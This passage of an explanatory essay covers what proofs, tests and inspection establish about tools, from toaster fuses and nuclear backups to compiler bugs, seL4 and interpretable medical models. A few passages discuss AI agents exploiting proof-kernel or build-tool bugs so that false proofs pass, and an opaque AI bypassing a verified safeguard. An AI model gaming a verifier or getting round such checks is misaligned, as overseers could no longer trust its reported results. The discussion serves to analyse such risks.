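The kernel may also have bugs. One commenter on the Computational Complexity post had the impression that bugs in Lean are so rare that they appear only in examples built to provoke them, and thought a misstated theorem was more likely. Another replied that a swarm of AI agents might find such a bug and exploit it. That worry seems fair, because a program that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted by a kernel is also searching for the kernel's mistakes, even if nobody intended that. A second kernel written by different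 programmers would help, provided the two don't share a mistake. Lean's timeline lists a public comparison of independent proof checkers that opened in 2026.

Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms, so a reader also has to check that a proof contains neither. She relies on her computer and her eyes too, as she would with any other method.

### Questions with no cheap check

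Small changes to a question can make its answer much harder to check. A driver can check that a program's delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. But this won't show that no shorter route exists, and for large sets of stops, nobody knows of a kind of short proof that always would.

Answers to most of the questions people ask each other are even harder to check. An investor can check a forecast of next year's house prices by waiting a year, but by then she has already bought the house. Most textbook claims, such as the mass of a sodium atom, are also hard to check. Someone who takes a friend's advice to change jobs may learn how the new job turns out, but never how the old one would have gone.

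A partial check can still be useful. The painter with the ladder can at least reject a sine above 1. Testing the arthritis drug baricitinib in patients also checked the software that had proposed it, though the testing was slow and expensive. A motorist can check that her car starts after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part she paid for.

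## What a proof of correct design establishes

Checking a tool's answers doesn't help when a wrong answer does its damage at once. Each answer from a toaster's controller switches the heater on or off, so a wrong one can start a fire before anyone can reject it. A builder can instead try to prove in advance that the design will never start a fire.

An argument based on a proof of correct design starts with a specification and a model that describes the tool and its surroundings precisely enough to reason about mathematically. A theorem states that anything that fits the model meets the specification. Assumptions connect the model to the real tool, for example that the switch cuts the current. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes the software version, in which engineers write both the claims and the design in a formal language and a computer generates or checks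 the proof.

For example, a digital toaster's program might store one number, the seconds of heating left. The number starts at zero. Pressing the start button sets it to 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180, depending on the dial. Otherwise the program lowers it by one each second until it reaches zero, and the heater is on only while the number is above zero. The builder can easily prove that the heater is always off once 180 seconds have passed since the last press, because a press sets the number to at most 180 and it then falls by one each second.

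The proof establishes this for button sequences of any length, which nobody could do by trying every case. The first minute alone allows 7^60 possible sequences, or about 5 followed by 50 zeros, because in each second a user can either leave the button alone or press it on one of six settings. Unlike a clean test record, a theorem applies equally to common inputs and to ones nobody has tried, provided they fit the model.

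The toaster could still burn the house down even though the theorem is true. If a child presses the button every two minutes, the heater never turns off, and the specification doesn't forbid this. The contacts in the switch might also weld together, so that current flows whatever number the program has stored. Everything that is assumed in a proof is called its trusted base, which here includes the clock, the switch and the specification.

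### A fuse that limits the toaster

A thermal fuse is a small part that permanently breaks a circuit when it gets too hot. Many hairdryers and coffee machines contain one. Suppose a builder puts a thermal fuse in a toaster, in series with the heater, and wants to prove that the casing never reaches 300°C. She makes five assumptions:

- The heater can draw current only through the fuse.
- The fuse opens within 10 seconds of reaching 240°C.
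- While current flows, the fuse warms by at most 2 degrees a second.
- After the current stops, leftover heat warms the fuse by at most another 15 degrees.
- No part of the casing is ever hotter than the fuse.

If the fuse never reaches 240°C, neither does the casing. If the fuse does reach 240°C, it can warm by at most 20 degrees before it opens and by 15 degrees afterwards, so

highest casing temperature ≤ 240 + (2 × 10) + 15 = 275°C

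The calculation doesn't involve the controller, so the limit would be the same even if the controller were a faulty chip or a program that nobody understands. A transparent part can therefore limit the harm an opaque part can do, much as the painter's knowledge of sines limited the harm her calculator could do. The controller can still spoil every slice, because the fuse prevents only what the toaster must never do.

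The list of assumptions also helps the builder find ways the limit could fail. If someone plugs a toaster made for 120 volts into a 240-volt socket, the heater produces about four times as much heat. At 8 degrees a second instead of 2, the calculated maximum rises to 335°C. Burning crumbs would keep heating the casing after the current stopped, and an owner who replaced a blown fuse with a piece of wire would remove the protection.

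Most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from tests. Testing a fuse destroys it, so the manufacturer has to test others from the same batch as the one that goes into a particular toaster. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 fuses all open in time, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. The proof therefore still needs black-box evidence, but it makes the tests of a very simple part the most important ones. A fuse responds to temperature and little else, so the manufacturer can be fairly sure it has tested the conditions that matter.

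### Designing a tool so that proofs are possible

A builder can't expect to be able to prove that every finished program is safe, even if it is. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

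The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can solve it. A method that could always decide whether a program will ever switch on a heater would also solve the halting problem. Given any program that has nothing to do with heaters, we could write a new one that runs the original to the end and then switches on a heater. The new program switches on the heater if and only if the original stops, so the method would tell us whether the original stops.

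Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the toaster's timer, or methods that sometimes return no answer. Strictly, it applies only to computers with unlimited memory. Someone could in principle check every state of a real computer, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Even very short programs can be too hard to reason about. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 2^68, or about 295 billion billion, but mathematicians have failed for decades to prove it. If a program accepted any positive whole number and kept a heater on until the sequence reached 1, proving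 that the heater always goes off would mean proving the conjecture.

Builders who want a proof therefore avoid writing programs like this. They might allow a loop only if it contains a counter that falls at every step, as the toaster's timer does, and keep each part small enough to reason about separately. Rushby notes that some verification systems require a demonstration that every function defined in terms of itself eventually finishes. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) also describes software that uses a formal safety requirement to generate a program that monitors whether the requirement is met.

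The restrictions that make a proof possible may make the tool too simple for its job. Some jobs also lack a precise specification. Nobody can prove that a spam filter catches all spam, for example, without first defining spam.

### The chance that a design is perfect

An engineer who has a proof may still doubt the specification, or the software that checked the proof. In 2000 Bev Littlewood suggested expressing this doubt as a probability that the program is imperfect. A perfect program, in this sense, will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it. A program can match its written specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong.

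Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job using comparable methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that are imperfect. Since a perfect program never fails,

probability of failure = probability of imperfection × probability of failure if imperfect

The last term can't be more than 1, so the probability of failure can't exceed the probability of imperfection.

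This limit is most useful over long periods. A program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing, whether people use it for a year or a century. By contrast, Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knew only that a program had not yet failed, could give it no better than an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already had.

A sound proof rules out both frequent and rare faults, whereas long testing gives much stronger evidence against frequent faults than rare ones. If a program is either perfect or fails once in 1,000 uses, 10,000 tests without a failure multiply the odds that it is perfect by 1 ÷ 0.999^10,000, or about 22,000. If the alternative is that it fails once in a billion uses, the same tests multiply the odds by only 1.00001.

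An observer's beliefs before testing also matter. Littlewood and Rushby cite a result that, as failure-free operation continues, people should increasingly attribute it to perfection rather than to a tiny failure rate. Someone who starts with Laplace's assumption can't do this, because that assumption spreads belief evenly over every rate from 0 to 1 and so gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. The observer needs some reason to give perfection a nonzero probability beforehand, and a simple design with a proof provides one.

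### A simple backup for a complicated system

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The backup uses hard-wired circuits and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby think its design is simple enough that someone might plausibly claim it has no faults. Some pacemakers also have a simple hardware backup for their main software.

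It would be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of two such systems to estimate how often both fail, even if separate teams built them. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system independently fails on 10% of the difficult ones and none of the others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million that multiplying their failure rates would give. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that engineers can't assume the programs fail independently.

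Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply a failure rate by a probability of imperfection. Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down when it should. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. A dangerous failure therefore requires both that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a difficult demand is no evidence about B. This gives

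probability that both fail on a demand ≤ A's failure rate × probability that B is imperfect

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the limit is 10^(−4) × 10^(−3) = 10^(−7), or one in ten million. Testing alone would require about 30 million demands without a failure to support this figure.

The figure is an average over two possibilities: a 99.9% chance that the two systems together never fail, and a 0.1% chance that they are no better than A alone. If an operator installed the same design in 50 reactors, B would be either perfect in all of them or imperfect in all of them.

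The calculation also depends on several conditions. Each system must be able to shut down the reactor without the other. The tests of A must match the demands it will meet in service, and the testers need a dependable way to tell whether it responded correctly. B must be perfect by the standard of what safety actually requires, and if anyone finds a fault in it during its final assessment, the engineers have to replace B and start again. The calculation covers only design faults, so the engineers must allow separately for parts that break or wear out.

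A further condition concerns the people who estimate the two probabilities. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the designers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some common cause defeats both systems:

probability that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × A's failure rate × probability that B is imperfect

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. In the example above, this raises the limit from one in ten million to about one in 99,000. Even if we were certain that B was perfect, the limit would then fall by only about 1%.

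In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the plane relied on whichever seemed healthier, but the one it chose had a fault that stopped its commands reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace these failures to one mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

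They suspect that the designers ignored the monitor to avoid false alarms, which are a drawback of having a backup. A system that can shut down a reactor can also do so when nothing is wrong, and a thermal fuse that opens too early disables a working toaster.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to combine the two estimates without assuming that an assessor's doubts about them are independent. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. She can then be 85% confident that the combined probability of failure is below one in 100 million. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the system could be much worse if her remaining 15% doubt is justified.

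The probability that B is imperfect is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but say that nobody has experience of assessing it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating records of similar earlier systems. Records alone would rarely be enough, because the rule of succession requires 998 perfect predecessors for a probability of imperfection of one in 1,000, and nobody can observe that even one of them was perfect. In practice, the number mostly reflects how much experts trust the specification, the proof and the tests.

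In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues require only that B be "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails so rarely that in practice it hardly differs from a perfect system. This seems a more realistic standard for anything that people build.

### Objections to proofs about programs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, restate it, use it and connect it with other results. Even then they can be wrong, as when Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. Nobody would read 20,000 lines of verification for a 300-line program, so De Millo and colleagues thought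 such a proof could never earn the same trust.

This part of the argument has held up poorly. A proof checker's kernel can check 20,000 lines, however tedious, so people need to read only the specification and the assumptions. Kempe's mistake also seems to count against relying on readers, who missed it for eleven years, whereas a kernel has checked every step of Gonthier's proof of the same theorem. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no program large enough to be useful would ever pass a verifier, but engineers have since verified a working compiler and an operating-system kernel.

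The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* later in 1979 that they had made some excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He complained that they had compared a sensible form of engineering that ignored verification with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted there were quite a few such supporters.

Their observations about specifications have held up better. Requirements for a program start out informal, so no formal proof can show that someone has written them down correctly. They mention that the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They add that a specification is a useful check only if it is independent of the program. If programmers change the specification whenever the program fails to match it, the eventual match is weak evidence, much like Roxanne's comparison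 of her petrol gauge with itself.

De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who think a system can't fail leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. This danger is a reason to keep safeguards such as the thermal fuse, but not to give up on proofs. Rushby recommends thorough testing of verified software partly because tests can expose a false assumption.

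The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in 1988. A theorem can be about an abstract program, but no theorem can guarantee what a computer will do, because a computer is a physical object. He was right about this, since the toaster's 275°C limit depends on how a piece of metal behaves, which nobody can prove from axioms. But the builder can still learn from the proof which facts about the metal she needs to establish, and that she can ignore the controller.

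Rushby replies that most people who verify software already know about these gaps. He suggests estimating how likely each one is to matter, then reducing that likelihood to a level that suits the danger. He worries most about errors in translating requirements and designs into formal language, then about parts of the system that nobody modelled, and least about bugs in the proof software. Researchers who ran mechanical checks on several specifications written in Z, a formal notation, found flaws in most of them.

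One way to find such flaws is to try to prove other properties that should hold if the specification is right. For example, the toaster's builder could try to prove that the heater always goes off within ten minutes of first coming on. The attempt would fail, revealing that the specification lets a child keep the heater on by pressing repeatedly.

Rushby's estimate excludes the possibility that engineers have misunderstood what the system needs to do, because that would undermine the whole safety case and not just the proof. This is a sensible way for engineers to divide their work. But he says such misunderstandings seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, so a passenger deciding whether to trust an aeroplane needs to consider them.

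### Principled and messy AI

AI researchers have disagreed about whether safe systems need a design that people understand from the start. In the 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favoured "principled" systems based on a theory of good reasoning. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wanted to find ways to make "messy" systems safe. Developers obtain these systems by training or automated search, without understanding how they reason.

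The minimax method for playing games is a simple example of a principled design. The program considers each possible move, assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A person could reason in the same way, so we can explain why the program chose a move. If a trained program chooses moves by steps that nobody understands, we have to judge it mainly by its record. That record is least useful for questions whose answers people can't score, because nobody could have corrected the program's mistakes on them during training.

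Christiano thought that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and that learned systems would probably be the most capable. A safe design wouldn't help much if developers chose something more powerful instead. So he wanted to adapt each powerful training method to produce safe systems without putting developers at much of a disadvantage. Failing that, he hoped to find a clear reason it couldn't be done, which might persuade developers to hold back.

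Another researcher replied that whether a system was principled or messy mattered less than what anyone could prove about the result. The researcher said that where people couldn't get a proof, they should at least have a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it. Christiano thought careful informal reasoning could sometimes rule out a particular danger. They don't seem to have settled the matter, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as still messy and imprecise.

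Christiano was right to expect the most capable systems to be learned, but their success doesn't provide the explanation that MIRI's researchers wanted. As with the spam filter, engineers can understand a training method well and still not know what a particular system has learned. In today's large language models, knowledge and decision-making are mixed together in one network, so researchers can't examine the decision-making separately.

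The emphasis on what people can prove seems right. Nobody has managed to prove that the Collatz rule always reaches 1, even though the program is short. But people can prove something useful about a toaster with an incomprehensible controller if it has a fuse.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose applying proof-based arguments to AI. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification within the model. They argue that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and that developers should have to demonstrate the safety of any system above some level of risk or capability. They think systems with these guarantees could plausibly remain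 competitive with systems that lack them.

The AI could remain opaque if something transparent limited what it could do. For instance, a learned program might choose the settings for a chemical plant while a small verified program blocked any setting that could raise the pressure too far. Like the argument for the thermal fuse, this one assumes that nothing bypasses the safeguard. If the learned program could also change the settings by another route, the verified program would be useless.

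The difficulty grows with the range of things the AI is allowed to do. The toaster's builder needed five assumptions about heat and wiring. A similar proof for a system that designs drugs would need a model of the human body that could predict which drugs will cause serious harm, and cardiologists in the 1980s couldn't predict that even for drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. By 2026 AI systems could write long formal proofs in hours, so proving the theorem should take much less work. But checking that the model of the body is accurate would still require trials on patients.

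## How verified systems have performed

A proof can be sound even though its model of the machine is wrong. One of the best-known examples is binary search, a program of about a dozen lines that finds an item in a sorted list. It looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. Jon Bentley proved a version correct and then tested it in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*. Joshua Bloch later wrote a similar version for Java's standard library. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that both contained the same bug, which stayed in the library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

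The bug is in the line that finds the middle of the remaining items:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Whole numbers on paper have no upper limit, but this type of number in Java can't exceed 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round and comes out 2^32 too low. Suppose a list has 1.5 billion items, numbered from 0, and the target is near the end. After one step, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999, so Java calculates

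low + high = 2,249,999,999 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,044,967,297

Half of this is about −1,022,483,648. No item has a negative number, so the program stops with an error. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem.

Bloch concludes that programmers must test their programs as well as prove them correct. Bentley did test his program, but the bug appears only with lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. A proof that modelled the limits of machine numbers would have failed at the faulty line. The example therefore supports using more accurate models in proofs at least as strongly as it supports more testing.

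### Random tests of compilers

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions for a processor. Most proofs about source code assume that the compiler works correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

Csmith generates random C programs that each have a single correct result under the rules of C. Yang and colleagues didn't know in advance what each program should print, so they compiled it with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler disagreed with the others, it was probably wrong. This method works only if compilers rarely share mistakes, and the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

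"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Engineers routinely used several of these compilers for safety-critical equipment. One version of the compiler GCC mistranslated a comparison so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

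The developers of CompCert, another of the 11, had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues still found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the program. They traced two more bugs to the formal model of one processor, which omitted the rule that a certain number must fit into 16 bits. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, below the minimum of −32,768. The oversight was much the same as in binary search, but the next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

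Tests using programs generated by Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. Csmith was designed mainly to find such bugs, and the tests on CompCert used about six years of processor time, so this is fairly strong evidence that the proof worked. It doesn't cover everything, because Csmith never generated programs with fractional numbers or text. CompCert also rearranges programs less aggressively than GCC does, so less can go wrong.

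Ordinary debugging also greatly reduced errors in the compiler LLVM. In a test with a million random programs, the rate at which it produced wrong code fell from about 0.25% in version 2.6 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found. But the improvement partly reflects fixes to the kinds of mistake Csmith can find, whereas CompCert's proof applies to every program within its assumptions, whether or not Csmith could have generated it.

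### A fault hidden in the compiler

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, pointed out that an attacker could alter a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could see this change, so the attacker would add a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this altered version, the attacker could delete both changes from the source. The source code of the password program and the compiler would then be clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain the attack.

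Csmith would almost certainly miss such an attack because the compiler misbehaves only on two particular programs, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently only when tested on rollers. Reading the source code or proving it correct wouldn't reveal the attack either.

David A. Wheeler's answer, published in 2005, uses a second, independent compiler. Suppose a company distributes a compiler that it built by having the compiler translate its own source code. A customer can check it in three steps:

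1. She translates the company's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source code specifies, although its instructions will differ from those in the company's version.
2. She uses this result to translate the same source code again.
3. She compares the new result with the company's compiler, bit by bit.

If the company's compiler matches its source code, and compiling the same code always gives the same output, the two should be identical. A difference reveals a problem, though not necessarily an attack. A match is good evidence only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden changes. Even then, it doesn't rule out faults visible in the source.

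### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and it should keep working when some of them crash. The rules by which the computers agree, called protocols, are hard to program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs.

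| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Tools that run the proof checks | 3 | IronFleet's build program reported success when the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
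| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about its surroundings. For example, Chapar's servers relied on the network never losing or duplicating messages, but the network they used can do both. Another bug crashed a function generated from Verdi's verified code. The function listed the requests a server had missed, and it ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

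The fault in IronFleet's build program was particularly serious because it could make any program appear verified, even one that asserted something false. The risk was real, because incompatible libraries in the IronFleet package did make the supplied prover crash.

Fonseca and colleagues exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines to turn off the server's protection against repeated requests. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that programs using the server could filter out repeats themselves. This division of work is reasonable only if the people who write those programs know that they need to filter out repeats.

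A specification can easily leave out a necessary requirement. The blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), by the computer scientist Gernot Heiser, gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. Suppose its specification requires a list of the right length, in ascending order, that contains only numbers from the original list. Given 1, 0, 1, the program could return 0, 0, 1 instead of 0, 1, 1 and still meet every requirement.

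Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding a bug in the protocols, while users and developers of four widely used unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Jones (2017) objects in a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the useful question is which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study doesn't answer that question, but finding no bugs in such error-prone code after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs had removed most of them.

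Companies can instead write ordinary code from a formally specified protocol, which is cheaper but gives weaker assurance. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes bugs in programs that follow Raft, the protocol Verdi also uses. Raft has a formal specification, but a human or AI programmer can still make mistakes when turning it into code.

### The seL4 kernel

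An operating system's kernel controls the computer's memory and how other programs may use it, so one bug can cause almost unlimited damage. seL4 is a very small kernel, and a team in Australia finished proving its main C code correct in 2009.

The proof deals with the kernel one call at a time. Sewell explains in *Dividing Big-Step* (slides for a 2025 talk) that each time the kernel takes over from another program, it runs one function that turns the current state of the machine into a new one and always finishes. The team proved that these functions do only what the specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes further proofs. One shows that the kernel prevents programs from changing data without permission. Another shows that the machine instructions match the C code, so users needn't trust the compiler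 on the processors this proof covers. This rules out Thompson's attack on the kernel itself, as long as nobody has tampered with the tools that check the match.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to take for granted. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. Some devices, such as network cards, can write directly to memory, and the proofs assume that none of them overwrites the kernel.

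Proving the kernel correct also uncovered many mistakes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and student projects had found only 16 before the team started verifying it in earnest. Slides from NICTA (2009), the institute where the group then worked, also list about 150 mistakes in the design and another 150 in the specification. The team had spent only two months on testing and debugging, so more testing would presumably have found more of the bugs. But the number of mistakes the proof exposed in the specification is notable, because a finished proof assumes that the specification is correct.

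The seL4 project says nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since 2009. The project has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code. For example, a user reported on the seL4 mailing list (2021) that a function for some Intel processors seemed to use the wrong operator and would always return zero. Nobody had verified the kernel for those processors.

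This record is impressive, but it is the project's own account, and it excludes mistakes in the specification. Anonymous commenters in the Hacker News discussion *The SeL4 Microkernel* claim, without confirmation, that the specification once allowed the kernel to overwrite part of a message. If that is true, a user who lost the message would probably call it a defect, but the project could correctly report no defects in verified code because the code did what the specification allowed.

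### Hardware outside the model

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modelled. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, a flaw called Rowhammer. A program could use this to alter data it has no permission to change, even if the kernel enforces every permission correctly.

In January 2018 researchers announced two flaws in processors, Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can sometimes use those traces to work out another program's secrets by timing its own memory reads.

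seL4 also has a proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets without permission, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing. seL4 openly acknowledges this. Flaws of this kind therefore don't make the theorem false. They do mean that someone with secrets to protect needs evidence about the processor as well.

### What a proof costs

microkerneldude gives the size of seL4's proof as 165,000 hand-written lines for 8,500 lines of code, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code. The work took 11 person-years, plus nine for reusable tools and libraries, including some for reasoning about the fixed-size numbers that caused the binary search bug. Leaving out those nine years, one person verified about 770 lines of code a year, or three to four each working day.

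*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) reports that designing, writing and verifying the seL4 kernel cost less than $400 per line, excluding tools and libraries. A comparable kernel without proofs had cost a third to a half as much. That seems a modest premium for such a critical component, but larger systems could be much more expensive to verify. The article cites a study in which proof length grew with the square of the length of the statement to be proved. If that holds generally, a specification twice as long needs four times as much proof. Dividing a system into ten equal, independent parts would then cut the work to a tenth, but the parts of seL4 depend on each other too much for this.

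In the 2025 post, Heiser gave solvers that search for proofs without human guidance almost no chance of verifying anything as complex as seL4 soon. His forecast may not apply to AI systems that write proofs step by step, like the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. But people would still have to check the specification, which for seL4 is about 4,900 lines long.

An AI system that could find a bug in a proof kernel by chance could also find one in the tools around it. If one of its many attempts crashed the prover, a build program like IronFleet's would report success. Fonseca and colleagues note that bugs in these tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary.

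### Testing what the proof takes for granted

If a theorem and its assumptions are true, any remaining faults must lie outside what the theorem covers. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the operating system or the core of the provers, which make up most of the trusted base. The bugs they found were in specifications, supporting tools and connecting code, usually only a few hundred lines that few other people had used. These parts are a good place to start testing, though the researchers looked mainly there and may have missed faults elsewhere.

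The researchers built a set of tests that duplicate messages, interrupt disk writes and make the operating system return errors. Other tests check that the verifier rejects programs that ought to fail. Another deliberately breaks a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, as the altered IronFleet server did, the specification probably has a gap. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

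seL4's developers likewise run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some check the assumptions about hardware, and others check whether verified code does what its designers intended.

Black-box testing is good at finding many of these faults because many false assumptions about a system's surroundings fail fairly often. If a network loses one message in 10,000, a test with 30,000 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one loss. A single loss was enough to leave a Chapar server permanently out of date. Testing is less useful for assumptions that fail only in extreme conditions. The researchers' tests missed the bug that made Verdi run out of memory, which appeared only when a server was half a million requests behind.

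## What inspecting the internals adds

Most tools have no proof of correctness, but people can still look inside them. A doctor can read the rules that a program applies to patients and may notice a dangerous one. Researchers did this in the mid-1990s while comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

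*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes programs that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of dying. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted list of risk factors. A third program was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

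The rule was true of the patients in the records because doctors usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with both conditions home.

Accuracy scores couldn't reveal the danger. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die if they go to intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. If doctors send all of them to intensive care, the records will show only the 5% death rate, however many patients those doctors treat. A program that predicts 5% will therefore do well on a test of any size that uses those records, and correcting it will lower its score. The prediction would become false only when hospitals started to act on it by keeping asthmatic patients at home.

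The researchers chose to use logistic regression on patients instead of the neural networks. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could fix that by changing one number. They also knew ways to fix the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

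### A readable model of pneumonia

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is both readable and accurate. It gives each patient a score:

risk score = baseline + effect of age + effect of asthma + … + effects of ten pairs of features

Each effect is a curve or a coloured map, so a doctor can see, for example, how the score changes between ages 50 and 90. On 4,352 test patients, the model had an 85.7% chance of ranking a patient who died above a survivor, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.9% for the better of two opaque methods.

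The new model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw that effect. They found similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers also noticed an odd shape in the heart-rate curve and discovered that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

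They could see what the model had learned about asthma by reading it, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients to see why that was dangerous. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is still good for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment, whereas a doctor has to choose the treatment.

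Someone without access to the internals could also have found the asthma effect by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The records had 46 features, so checking each one this way would not have taken long. Reading the model shows effects that nobody thought to test, but a patient enough experimenter can test all of them.

### Audits of prediction models

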